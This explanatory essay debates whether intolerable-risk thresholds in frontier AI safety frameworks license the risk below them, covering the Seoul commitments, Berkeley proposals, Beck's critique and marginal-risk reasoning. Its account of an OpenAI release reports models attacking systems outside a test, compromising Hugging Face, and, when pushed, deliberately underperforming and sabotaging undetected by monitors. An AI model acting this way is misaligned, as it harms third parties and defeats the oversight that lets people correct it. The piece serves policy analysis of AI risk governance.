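# The objection that intolerable-risk thresholds license frontier AI development

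## What an intolerable-risk threshold is

An intolerable-risk threshold is a level of danger from an AI system, or a sign of that danger, at which a developer should not build or release the system without first adequately reducing the risk. Companies and governments discuss such thresholds mostly for frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable existing ones. The harms they consider are mostly severe, such as biological weapons, large cyberattacks and the loss of human control over a system. The aim is to decide, before a model is ready for release, how much risk would be too much.

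Critics worry that if a company promises only to avoid intolerable risk, it may treat any risk below the threshold as allowed. How justified this worry is depends partly on what the companies promised.

### The promise made in Seoul

On 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, the governments of the UK and South Korea announced the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies had agreed to. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, China's Zhipu.ai and others. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* (2024). Each company agreed to publish a safety framework, a policy on its thresholds, tests and safeguards for severe risks,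 before the next summit in France, though a few already had one.

The central clause of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) commits companies to setting thresholds at which severe risks from a model, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". The policy archive AGORA has the full text.

A company reaches the threshold when a severe risk rises to a level that the company set in advance. It may define that level by what the model can do, by an estimate of risk, by the safeguards in place or by the setting in which people will use the model. It should take advice from "trusted actors", including its home government where appropriate, explain how it chose the threshold, and give specific examples of intolerable situations. It must also be possible to tell whether a model has crossed the threshold. But the text contains no figure and no list of dangers,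 so two companies could set very different thresholds and both keep the promise.

The words "unless adequately mitigated" allow a company to continue developing and to release a model that reaches the threshold, if the company itself judges that the residual risk (the risk left after safeguards) would stay below the threshold. The companies promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" only "in the extreme", where no safeguard can reduce the risk enough.

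The text does not specify how much risk below the threshold is acceptable. Whatever the level of risk, the companies agreed to assess risks throughout a model's life, test their models by attacking them, invest in cybersecurity and prioritize research on risks to society. But the stated purpose of finding additional safeguards is to keep risks below the thresholds. The commitments do not require companies to cut risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", as the rule known as ALARP requires of operators, and they do not approve whatever risk remains.

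Others have been less careful to leave a gap between intolerable and acceptable risk. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, an issue brief by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes thresholds as "establishing clear boundaries for acceptable levels of risk". Setting a boundary for acceptable risk makes a stronger claim than setting one for intolerable risk, because it also implies that risks below the line are acceptable.

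### Risk, capability, compute and red lines

People use the word "threshold" for several different instruments, and arguments about one often fail against another.

A risk threshold sets the limit directly in terms of the likelihood and severity of harm. The usual example comes from aviation, where the US Federal Aviation Administration holds that failures which would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) sketches a possible AI version, in which the likelihood of cybercriminals using a system to cause X amount of economic damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points.

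Filling in X and Y is the hard part. The OECD and the UK AI Security Institute asked specialists from the nuclear, aviation and AI industries about this at the Paris summit, and reported the discussion in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI: Insights from the AI Action Summit*. Participants said the danger from frontier systems is hard to estimate because the systems are new, keep changing, serve many purposes and have little record of past incidents. Some replied that the nuclear industry was also young when people there began to discuss thresholds.

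Most companies have settled for capability thresholds instead, which describe what a model can do and usually name the safeguards it then requires. OpenAI, for instance, sets one at the point where a model gives people with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. A developer can test for that, but the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that capability is an indirect measure of risk and can fail to reflect how people will use a system after release.

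Compute thresholds are cruder still. They are based on the number of calculations used to train a model. The best-known example is in the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Compute is easy to measure, but better algorithms can produce a dangerous model with less of it, so the Forum regards these thresholds as at best a first filter for deciding which models to examine more closely.

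A red line is a capability, behaviour or use that is out of bounds whatever the safeguards. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) suggests self-replication, a model's ability to copy itself, as a possible red line, with the working threshold set several levels below it. Beth Barnes, the founder of the model-testing organisation METR, used the term more loosely when the Seoul commitments came out, welcoming them as "red lines" where development would become unacceptably dangerous "without adequate mitigation". These are thresholds in the Seoul sense, since a company can cross them with enough mitigation.

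### A release decision, step by step

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 is a good example because the model was above the threshold and the company published its reasoning during the process. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) set the rules.

The process starts with a threat model, which is an account of how some capability could lead to severe harm. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. In cybersecurity, OpenAI fears that a model able to break into almost any software would let a lone actor hack military or industrial systems, or OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI derived two capability thresholds from this threat model. A model reaches the lower one, High, if it removes the bottlenecks that limit existing kinds of attack, for example by automating whole operations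 against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches the higher one, Critical, if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working attacks ("zero-day exploits") without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack from start to finish when given only a goal.

At the High level, OpenAI must have safeguards in place before release. At the Critical level, it also needs them during development, and it must halt further development until it has specified which safeguards would be good enough.

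After testing Astra, OpenAI announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level, and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on its latest models intended for release. Astra was one reason for this pause. Another was an earlier incident in which OpenAI's agents compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test.

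OpenAI published fuller results on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known flaws. That score might have reflected material the model had seen in training, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did far better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test. In expert-led assessments, it built an attack that escaped a hardened browser's protections and ran commands on the underlying computer after someone opened a single HTML file.

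OpenAI then compared Astra with the Critical threshold, which took judgement because the framework attaches no number to words like "many" and "hardened". It concluded that Astra was its first model to meet the threshold.

Safeguards do not undo a finding like that, because a model that can write zero-day exploits can still write them after its developer adds monitors and filters. Astra therefore stayed above the capability threshold, and OpenAI had to show that the remaining risk was low enough. It considered both misuse by malicious users and harmful action by the model on its own initiative. To limit misuse, it trained Astra to refuse more reliably. In tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for cyber assistance, compared with 59% for Sol. Classifiers outside the model were meant to catch some of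 what got through, and OpenAI at first allowed only a small group of testers to use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work. To limit harmful action by the model, OpenAI added monitors that check its reasoning and actions and can stop a task. It also planted decoy targets in a set of very difficult exercises to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems rather than solve the problem. Sol, without its production safeguards, tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra in none.

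Under OpenAI's procedure for the decision, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, company leadership accepts or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the process. The company judged that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" and released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. Some of the residual risk was visible at the time. In *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. In tests where the company pushed it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform, and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks, without being detected.

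OpenAI described the first of its models to cross its highest cybersecurity threshold as the most capable it had ever broadly deployed. Deploying the model did not breach the Seoul wording, which works in roughly this way. The threshold led to delay, stricter security and a good deal of testing, and OpenAI itself then decided whether the safeguards were sufficient.

### The Berkeley recommendations

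The Seoul text left open what the thresholds should be, and agreement has been slow. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, August 2025) found that it was still unclear which specific thresholds would be appropriate. In February 2025, Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity published one of the more detailed attempts to specify them, with advice for both companies and regulators.

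Their definition of intolerable risk is broad. It takes in severe harm to public safety and human rights, inequality, economic loss, and "an unwelcome alteration of values and societal norms". The harm may come from deliberate misuse, from a system that fails, from a chain of events that nobody intended, or from several failures at once. They then pick out eight categories:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons
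- cyberattacks
- model autonomy, in the sense of a loss of human oversight
- persuasion and manipulation
- deception
- toxicity, including sexual abuse imagery
- discrimination
- socioeconomic disruption

This is a wider scope than that of their first draft, from November 2024, which had kept to malicious uses of a model's capabilities.

For CBRN weapons, a model reaches the proposed threshold when it is "substantially more useful" than baseline sources for information, planning and practical support in malicious use. Baseline sources include internet archives, scientific literature and technical manuals. Raman and colleagues take "substantial" to mean more than detectable, and they recommend measuring the difference with uplift studies, which compare people's performance with and without the model's help.

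A model's marginal risk is the risk it adds to what already exists, so the measurement depends heavily on the baseline. Raman and colleagues warn against measuring it only against other available models. Each release could then be a little more dangerous than the last and still stay within the threshold, while the total risk kept growing. OpenAI avoids this problem in its biological threshold by using the tools available in 2021 as a fixed baseline.

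A model can meet the threshold for cyber operations in any of three ways. It might have enough expertise and ingenuity to help create new or highly sophisticated attacks. It might change attackers' methods faster than defences can develop. Or it might make attacks so efficient that attackers pursue targets they had previously left alone. All three are much easier to meet than OpenAI's Critical level. A model that helps a skilled person devise a new attack would meet the Berkeley threshold, but OpenAI's requires the model to do the work without human guidance.

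Raman and colleagues deliberately set the lower bar to leave a margin of safety. Crossing it does not always have the same consequence, and some of their thresholds would call for closer risk management but not a halt. Their examples of how a developer might make a threshold more exact use the placeholders x% and y%, much like the X and Y of Koessler and colleagues.

### The objections and the reply

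The permission objection is that a threshold for intolerable risk in effect approves all the risk below it. The Future of Life Institute, in *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), read the thresholds in Anthropic's policy of the time as the "upper bound" of what the company considered acceptable under its existing safeguards. Other critics object that a preoccupation with catastrophe draws attention away from the harms AI systems already do, such as discrimination and the spread of misinformation. Critics also object to self-certification, in which a developer sets its own threshold, tests its own model and declares that the model passes. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of twelve companies' policies, found the commitments too vague to show reliably whether a company had kept them. Defenders mainly reply that a threshold is a minimum requirement,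 not a permission. They say it marks where a developer must stop unless it can make the system safe enough, and leaves every other reason to reduce risk in force.

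## The objection that a threshold approves everything below it

Suppose a company promises never to release a model whose risk of causing a catastrophe reaches a certain level. According to the permission objection, this promise in effect permits the company to release any model whose risk is lower.

Forbidding whatever reaches T does not logically imply permitting everything below it. It implies only that whatever is permitted must fall short of T. A landlord who evicts tenants for arson, for example, has not agreed to let them play loud music at three in the morning. The objection assumes that everything below T is permitted, but the company never promised that.

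Critics therefore need another premise to get from the ban to the permission. They have used several, and some prove much more than others.

### From a ban to a permission

The objection's simplest premise is that people may do whatever no rule forbids. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that risk tolerances in AI are "often left up to AI companies", although regulators can identify some risks as unacceptable and prohibit them by law. If a company's own threshold is the only rule that applies, this premise permits any development that stays below it.

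The company was already free to develop its models before it wrote the threshold, and the threshold took away some of that freedom. It permits what falls below it only in the sense that it doesn't forbid it. To blame the threshold for the freedom that remains, a critic has to add that there would otherwise have been a stricter rule. Some critics argued this in 2023. They expected companies to offer their voluntary policies to governments as a model for regulation, and they expected officials, who would struggle to tell a strong policy from a weak one, to write the weak one into law. Supporters thought that modest early rules would make stricter ones easier to pass. This disagreement is about politics, so analysing the word "threshold" will not settle it.

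The objection also assumes that listeners will take a limit as approval of whatever falls below it. If a doctor's only advice to a patient is to stay under ten drinks a day, the patient will probably conclude that nine is fine, assuming that the doctor would have mentioned any other concerns about drinking. In the same way, a company that names only the worst outcomes suggests that it finds the rest acceptable.

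People do draw this kind of inference, but a speaker can cancel it, as the doctor can by adding "and preferably none". In their Berkeley recommendations, Raman and colleagues describe AI-generated misinformation as arguably not yet intolerable, but call in the same passage for immediate efforts to reduce it. They also use a "critical" level of risk that is lower than the intolerable one. For example, a model with even a very small risk of leaking private data may be unsuitable for handling health or voter records, though it may suit other uses. They also quote a draft of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which asked developers to state when they would stop because they could not keep risk below an unacceptable level, and when they would stop because they could not appropriately mitigate risk already below it. That draft cannot be read as approving everything below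 the unacceptable level. A policy that lists only catastrophes does invite the inference, but its drafters could prevent it with a few more sentences, provided that the company then acts on them.

Critics also expect companies to use their thresholds as a defence. After a complaint or an accident, a company can point out that its model passed every test in its policy. This shows only that the company kept a promise to avoid the worst, and it might still have neglected a cheap safeguard. Whoever hears the defence, such as a court, a regulator or a customer, decides whether to accept it, so any permission comes partly from them.

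A written policy can also count against the company that wrote it. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, consider a company that recognises a risk, installs safeguards and later weakens them because a competitor has weaker ones. If someone is then harmed, the company will find it hard to argue that the risk was unforeseeable, because it had acknowledged the risk in writing.

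The last premise is a matter of definition. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025), whose main complaint is about who gets to set the limits, defines a risk threshold as the level above which someone must act and "below which risks may be accepted". The *International AI Safety Report* describes thresholds that "distinguish acceptable from unacceptable risks", and the Frontier Model Forum similarly refers to boundaries for acceptable risk. Under such definitions, the critic needs no further argument for this premise, since accepting the risks below a threshold is part of what "threshold" means.

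Other industries show that a threshold for intolerable risk need not make everything below it acceptable. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UK nuclear industry treats a risk of death as "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in 1,000,000. Risks in the hundredfold range between those figures are neither, so an operator there has not crossed the intolerable line but has not earned approval either. If a single line does both jobs, that middle range disappears and everything just below the intolerable becomes acceptable. The Seoul commitments draw one line and call it only "intolerable", so the objection does not hold against their wording, though it does hold against any policy that draws the same line and calls what lies below it acceptable.

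### The complaint about "responsible scaling"

Anthropic published the first responsible scaling policy in September 2023. Scaling means training larger models with more data and computing power. The policy set out the safeguards that each level of capability would require. ARC Evals, the testing group now called METR, promoted the same approach to other companies.

Critics familiar with how other dangerous industries manage risk disliked the name "responsible scaling" from the start. They argued that a safety test should leave open whether the developer will go ahead, while the name implies before the test that it will. Others read the policy as permission to keep scaling unless the company's own staff and trustees considered a catastrophe likely enough to stop. One criticism was that "catastrophic scaling" would be a more accurate name if a model carried even a 1% risk of catastrophe. The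 proposed replacement was "voluntary safety commitments", along with a statement that nobody had shown the measures to be sufficient and that governments should not adopt them as law.

The complaint was somewhat unfair to the documents of the time, which included a commitment to pause if safeguards were not ready, but it has become fairer since. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research nonprofit in London, reports that Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in version 3.0, published in February 2026, though the company did not lower any of its existing safeguards. Anthropic argued that some of its old commitments made sense only if other companies matched them, since otherwise it might fall behind and safety would suffer. The company has moved partway towards its critics on the policy's name. Anthropic (2026) introduced the new version as "the voluntary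 framework we use to mitigate catastrophic risks", but the old name is still on the cover of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July.

The more serious criticism was that the 2023 policies set capability thresholds without first setting a limit on risk. In ordinary risk management, an organisation first decides the highest probability it will accept for a harm of a given severity. It then looks for everything that could cause such a harm, estimates the risk, and keeps reducing it until the estimate is under the limit. One proposed threshold for biological weapons was a model that could make most people with any life-sciences degree about as effective as specialists with PhDs. A model that could do this for only a tenth of them would fall below that threshold. That might be acceptable, but nobody can tell without a stated limit on the risk itself.

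The same difficulty affects words like "unlikely". Anthropic's first policy described a model at its third safety level as unlikely to be able to survive on its own in the real world. A reader could take that to mean a chance of one in ten or one in a thousand, and that hundredfold difference matters a great deal for a catastrophe. If a model did survive on its own, nobody could tell whether the company had misjudged the risk or been very unlucky.

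This charge differs from the permission objection, and in one respect it is the opposite. These critics were willing to let a company accept some risk, but objected that it had not stated how much. They wanted it to publish a figure, which would make the acceptance explicit. Companies have been slow to do so. In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored every company it assessed below 25% on defining its risk tolerance in terms that outsiders could verify.

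### Beck on permissible poison

The sociologist Ulrich Beck would not have seen publishing a figure as an improvement. In *Risk Society*, Beck (1992) attacked the official limits on toxins in air, water and food, decades before AI thresholds existed. "Whoever limits pollution has also concurred in it", he wrote. He granted that such limits may prevent the very worst, but he also called them "blank checks" to poison nature and people a little. People then argue about how much counts as a little.

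His main example was a German decree on the maximum amounts of pesticides and other chemicals in food and tobacco. The decree started from the question of how far people may poison each other, rather than from the principle that they should not. Once the limits exist, Beck argued, a producer who respects them has officially poisoned nobody, whatever the food contains. When people later report illnesses, experts can reply that the limits were met, and the sick have to prove that one particular substance harmed them. This is the premise about compliance as a defence, and Beck makes it more forceful than its AI versions usually are because he follows it through to the people who fall ill.

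Beck thought the gaps in the decree were even more dangerous than its limits. Whole families of toxins were missing from it because the law did not class them as pesticides, so producers could circulate them freely. Regulators usually took three or four years to appraise a new compound, during which its makers could sell it without restraint. AI policies have a similar weakness. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* found companies working from set categories, such as weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, without establishing ways to identify risks outside them. A danger missing from the list has no threshold, so a company can increase it to any level without crossing one.

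Beck also doubted that the people setting the limits knew as much as they claimed. They extrapolated safe doses for humans from animals, but guinea pigs are ten to twenty times more sensitive than mice to TCDD, the dioxin released in the industrial accident at Seveso in Italy, and thousands of times more sensitive than hamsters. Officials allowed for such differences with a "safety factor", which Beck regarded as a guess expressed as a number. The effect on people would emerge only after the substance was in circulation, when nobody would be systematically recording it. Developers face a similar problem when they infer from tests how a model will behave in the world, although they can monitor how people use it after release, and some do.

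The force of this objection depends on what thresholds are compared with. Beck's alternative was not to poison people at all, a premise he called "not totally absurd". Compared with that, any limit above zero is a concession, and whoever sets it shares responsibility for the harm it allows. But a limit is still an improvement on having none, as Beck concedes in his remark about preventing the worst. His argument therefore counts against thresholds only for someone who thinks the harm can be avoided altogether. That is possible for some pesticides. For frontier AI it would mean not building the systems, which is close to the position of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants development halted. People who reject that option can still learn from Beck that a limit tends to change the question from whether to accept a risk to how much of it to accept, and that once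 the limit is in place, someone should keep asking whether to accept the risk at all.

### The marginal-risk ratchet

The objection that a threshold approves everything below it is most convincing when a company measures risk against what its competitors have already released, because every release then increases the amount of risk the threshold allows.

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks. Williams and colleagues, who work at GovAI, found that at least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred in some way to risk relative to competitors' models. Amazon only hints at this, in a clause about what a model adds to "existing tools". The comparison is central to Meta's policy, because a model reaches Meta's critical threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without "this particular model". Taken literally,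 if two available models can each enable the same attack, neither reaches the threshold. How Meta applies the test in practice was unclear.

Anthropic's policy widened this exception over time. The 2023 version allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. Critics objected even to that, because every company believes it is one of the responsible ones. From October 2024 the policy covered a much more ordinary situation. If another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, reasoning that it would add little to the total risk. It would also acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

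OpenAI added a comparable clause in April 2025, with tighter conditions. The company must rigorously confirm that the other developer has released such a model, judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the other developer. Google DeepMind made a similar change in version 3.0 of its policy, which allows it to justify deployment by the marginal increase in risk relative to competitors. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* lowered the company's score partly for this reason.

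The companies reasonably argue that if a dangerous model with weak safeguards is already on the market, a terrorist can use that one. A second company would then be spending heavily on safeguards that will not stop the attack.

Suppose everyone reasons this way, and a rule allows each new release to add up to 10% to the risk of the best model already available. If the first model has a risk of 1, the next may have a risk of 1.1, the one after that 1.21, and so on. Eight further releases at this limit would more than double the risk (1.1^8 is about 2.14) without any of them breaking the rule, and 24 would raise it to almost ten times the original.

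The permitted steps also get larger. The first release added 0.10 to the risk and the eighth added about 0.19, although each was a 10% increase. This is one reason Koessler and colleagues want thresholds to state increases in absolute terms. They note that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks.

A stricter percentage would help less than it seems to. If each release may add only 1%, the risk takes 70 releases to double, but developers can add risk at the same rate by making smaller releases more often. David Krueger, an AI researcher, makes this point against the whole idea of marginal risk. More developers also mean more releases. If ten companies each raise the risk by 1% in a month, the total goes up by about 10%.

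The invented rule lets risk climb only because it combines a moving baseline with an allowance greater than zero. If the rule had compared every model with the first one, the second release to use its full allowance would have broken it, and the risk would have stayed at or below 1.1. If it had kept the moving baseline but allowed no increase, no single system would have been riskier than the first, however many releases followed. European transport regulation has a principle of this kind, known by its French initials GAMAB, which requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. The example is therefore a good argument against one design, but not against thresholds with a fixed limit. It also assumes that every release uses its whole allowance and that society's defences do not improve in the meantime, and neither has to be true.

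Raman and colleagues warn against using other available models as the baseline, and their warning is sharpest for openly released models. Justifying those by comparison with earlier releases would be "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy", they write, because a company cannot take such a model back. A company can shut off access to a model that runs on its own servers, but once people have downloaded a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), every later comparison will include that model.

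*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a workshop paper by Alaga and Chen, names two kinds of baseline. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only 2023 technology. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. Alaga and Chen found that developers did not consistently state which baseline they used, and recommend that developers do so and prepare to reduce total risk before it becomes unacceptable. OpenAI has used both kinds, since its biological threshold uses the fixed 2021 baseline but its clause on lowering safeguards refers to competitors.

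The rise in risk would be harder to see than in the example, because nobody can measure catastrophic risk to within 10%. Anthropic's clause relied on the word "small" and OpenAI's on "meaningfully". Williams and colleagues add that a company would first have to judge how capable a competitor's model is and how good its safeguards are, mostly from public information. Companies struggle to make these judgments even about their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections in May 2025, it had not yet determined whether the model needed them.

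The claim that a second unsafe model adds little risk also depends on the kind of harm. For deliberate misuse, it holds only if attackers know about the first unsafe model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. The last condition is doubtful, since models with different strengths can do more harm together. For accidents, such as a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice, the claim mostly fails because the harm grows with the number of users. If two models each have a 1% chance of escaping human control, the danger is roughly twice that from one, and each could make the other more dangerous.

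Krueger also has a moral objection. If a laboratory's security is so poor that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, learning that another laboratory is equally careless would not make its conduct acceptable. Williams and colleagues describe a legal version, in which a worker spends a career at five asbestos mines, any two of which would have been enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's operator could truthfully say that its own precautions would not have prevented the cancer, but some courts would hold all five operators liable.

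Krueger first estimated that with three to ten frontier developers, one developer's marginal risk should be roughly a third to a tenth of the total, which is still a lot. A critic responded with a toy example in which three developers each have an 80% chance of building a system able to kill everyone, and whichever gets there first has a 90% chance of failing to make it safe. The chance of disaster is about 89% with all three developers and 86% with two, so the third adds less than three percentage points. Krueger agreed that his estimate was too naive. But the smaller figure strengthens the case against judging developers by marginal risk. When disaster is almost certain, each developer's contribution can look small, and a rule that checks only contributions will approve all of them.

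Comparison with competitors can also pull standards up. According to GovAI, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy commits the company to matching competitors' safeguards that are more effective and cost about the same. The ratchet towards danger comes from clauses that let companies copy competitors' lapses, and a rule that let them copy only improvements would not create one.

### Five developers under one limit

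Even with a fixed baseline, developers can each stay below a threshold while their combined risk exceeds it. In a second invented example, a rule forbids any developer from running a risk of catastrophe of 1% or more a year. Five developers each run a risk of 0.9%, so all five comply.

If the risks are independent, the chance that a year passes without a catastrophe is 0.991^5, or about 95.6%. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore about 4.4%, more than four times the limit that every developer respected. Over ten years, the chance is 1 − 0.991^50, or about 36%.

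Beck made the same point with a joke about several poisoners on trial, who expect to be acquitted because none of them exceeded the permitted dose. He was criticizing the practice of setting a separate limit for each toxin when people take in all of them at once. He added that substances can strengthen one another's effects, which would make the combined harm greater than the sum of the separate harms.

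The independence assumption is somewhat doubtful for AI because the developers use similar technology, so if one company's methods are unsafe, the others' probably are too. In the extreme case, where either all five systems fail in a given year or none does, the combined risk for that year is still only 0.9%. If the uncertainty is about whether the technology is safe at all, and the answer stays the same from year to year, ten years may carry little more risk than one. Competition, however, can raise the combined risk by leading each developer to take risks it would not take alone. The 36% figure therefore illustrates how quickly separate risks can add up, and quoting it as a forecast would be a mistake.

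The example does show that a threshold is incomplete without a unit. A limit of 1% a year could apply to a model, a company or the whole industry, and these are very different rules. To keep the industry's total below 1% a year, five developers with equal and independent risks must each stay below about 0.2% a year. To keep the total below 1% over a decade, each must stay below about 0.02% a year. The older industries also state their limits per unit (per flight-hour in aviation and per plant-year in nuclear power), so more flights or plants mean more total risk there too. Their regulators can count the flights and plants when they set the limit.

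If the invented rule had applied to the five developers together, they would have broken it in the first year. The example is therefore a fairly strong reason not to let each company choose its own threshold, but it doesn't justify abandoning thresholds. No developer could have discovered the problem by examining its own model, however honestly. Somebody has to collect the five estimates, add them up, and decide who must cut back. Koessler and colleagues also warn that if companies are told to include their competitors' expected systems in the baseline, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

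Ziosi and colleagues list measuring risk across the whole industry as an unsolved problem, and they spread responsibility for it among developers, researchers, outside evaluators, standards bodies and intergovernmental organisations.

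## The reply that a threshold is a minimum and not a permission

Defenders of intolerable-risk thresholds think the permission objection mistakes a minimum requirement for a permission. A minimum-wage law forbids employers to pay below a set amount. Few people take it to mean that the minimum is fair pay, and an employer who pays the minimum can't cite the law to silence staff who want more. Similarly, a developer whose model stays below a threshold has met one requirement, and every other reason to make the model safer still applies.

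### A rule that only forbids

Defenders first argue that, as a matter of logic, a ban restricts a developer without granting any new freedom. On this view, critics who dislike what remains permitted should ask for more rules.

This reply works only if the threshold is purely a prohibition. A legislature could add a clause that makes compliance a complete defence against lawsuits, or one that lets the threshold override stricter local rules. Either clause would allow conduct that the law used to punish or ban, and the critics would then be right. But the permission would come from the added clause, which the legislature could leave out.

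Defenders add that the threshold is rarely the only promise. The Seoul commitments also include promises that apply at every level of risk. Raman and colleagues call thresholds "one component in enabling AI safety" and also want developers to accept concrete accountability and fund better ways to measure and reduce risk. The civil-society group Global Partners Digital, or GPD (2026), points out that states and companies are already legally required to respect rights such as privacy and equality. In addition to those duties, it wants enforceable red lines as a "minimum common denominator for accountability".

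### What the Berkeley proposal asks for below the line

Raman and her co-authors at Berkeley also describe what a developer should do about a model that has not reached a threshold. They would set most thresholds at about the point where a model adds "substantial" risk, which leaves a margin before the risk becomes severe. Tests can detect smaller increases, such as a 10% improvement in the accuracy of a model's answers about weapons. They say a developer that finds one should treat it as a sign that the model may have other dangerous abilities, test more widely and in more depth, and invest in safeguards before the increase becomes substantial.

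Raman and colleagues reject the seemingly safer rule that any detectable increase in risk is intolerable, because it would punish careful measurement. A developer whose test was sensitive enough to find a small effect would have to stop, while one with a crude test could miss the same effect and continue. Critics tend to overlook that the space below the threshold lets developers look hard for danger without having to stop when they find a little.

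The proposal also covers results that don't clearly fall above or below the threshold. Suppose the threshold is a 20-percentage-point rise in the share of people who can complete some dangerous task with a model's help. A study estimates the rise at 12 points, with a confidence interval from 3 to 21. The estimate is well below the threshold, but the upper end of the interval is above it, so the Berkeley group would have the developer run a larger study. The interval's width shrinks with the square root of the number of participants, so about 30% more participants would bring the upper end just below 20 if the estimate stayed at 12. If the estimate rose, the developer would learn that the risk may be higher than the first study suggested.

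Raman and colleagues suggest wider margins where a mistake is harder to undo. For models whose weights the developer intends to publish, they suggest a threshold halfway to the ability of a human expert. They also want developers to disregard safeguards when applying some thresholds, because users can get around safeguards with jailbreaks or remove them by further training. This is stricter than the Seoul wording, which lets a company cross a threshold if it judges its safeguards good enough. They also reject unmitigated risk elsewhere in a field as a sufficient excuse for a developer to be equally careless.

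It would be unfair to read this proposal as approving whatever falls below its thresholds. That doesn't settle whether anyone will carry out the duties it describes.

### A reason to refuse a release

The same five researchers made a more practical argument in June 2025. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) describes thresholds as "one of the only mechanisms" that might make a company willing to refuse a release. An employee who objects a week before a launch usually has to argue the whole case from the beginning, against colleagues who can point to deadlines and revenue. If the company has already written down what would be too dangerous, the employee only has to show that the model fits the description, and a regulator is in a similar position.

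The Frontier Model Forum makes the industry's case that, without thresholds set in advance, safety decisions may become "more ad hoc". It adds that defences against biological and cyber threats can take a long time to prepare, so developers need to know early which threats to prepare for. In *The AI Red Line Challenge*, Randolph similarly argues that impact assessments have real consequences only if "no go" is a possible result. Environmental assessments routinely allow for that.

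In one of Newman's examples, Google acted before its model reached the company's threshold. When Google released a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, it reported that the model had passed an "early warning" level for cyberattacks, set below the level Google considers critical. Google thought revisions in the next few months might reach the critical level, and it sped up its work on safeguards. This is close to what the Berkeley proposal recommends. Newman and colleagues welcomed the disclosure but found it "chilling" that Google alone had decided where the threshold was, whether the model had crossed it and what to do next.

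The argument that thresholds help people say no is older than the Seoul commitments. When many people were calling for a pause in AI development, Evan Hubinger's *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023) replied that responsible scaling policies (RSPs) already contained one. Hubinger disclosed that he worked at Anthropic and had helped draft its policy. He reasoned that anyone who wants a pause rather than a permanent stop must have some idea of when it should end. If a company writes that condition into its policy, the pause begins when a model reaches a certain capability and ends when the company can show that the model is safe.

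Hubinger thought this had a better chance than a general pause because companies would more readily accept limits on future models than give up something they already had. Governments could later turn the promises into law, because officials know how to deal with a reckless minority once most companies have accepted a standard. For models that might be able to take control from humans, he wanted policies to leave the safety test blank, since nobody knew how to write one. A company that reached that level would have to stop until researchers understood the inner workings of models well enough to write the test.

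Several readers instead took the blank to mean that the company would keep scaling and work out the safety measures later. One wanted policies to name the tests, the scores that would trigger a halt and the scores that would end it. Anthropic later dropped its pause commitment, which supports the doubt about whether a company would stop.

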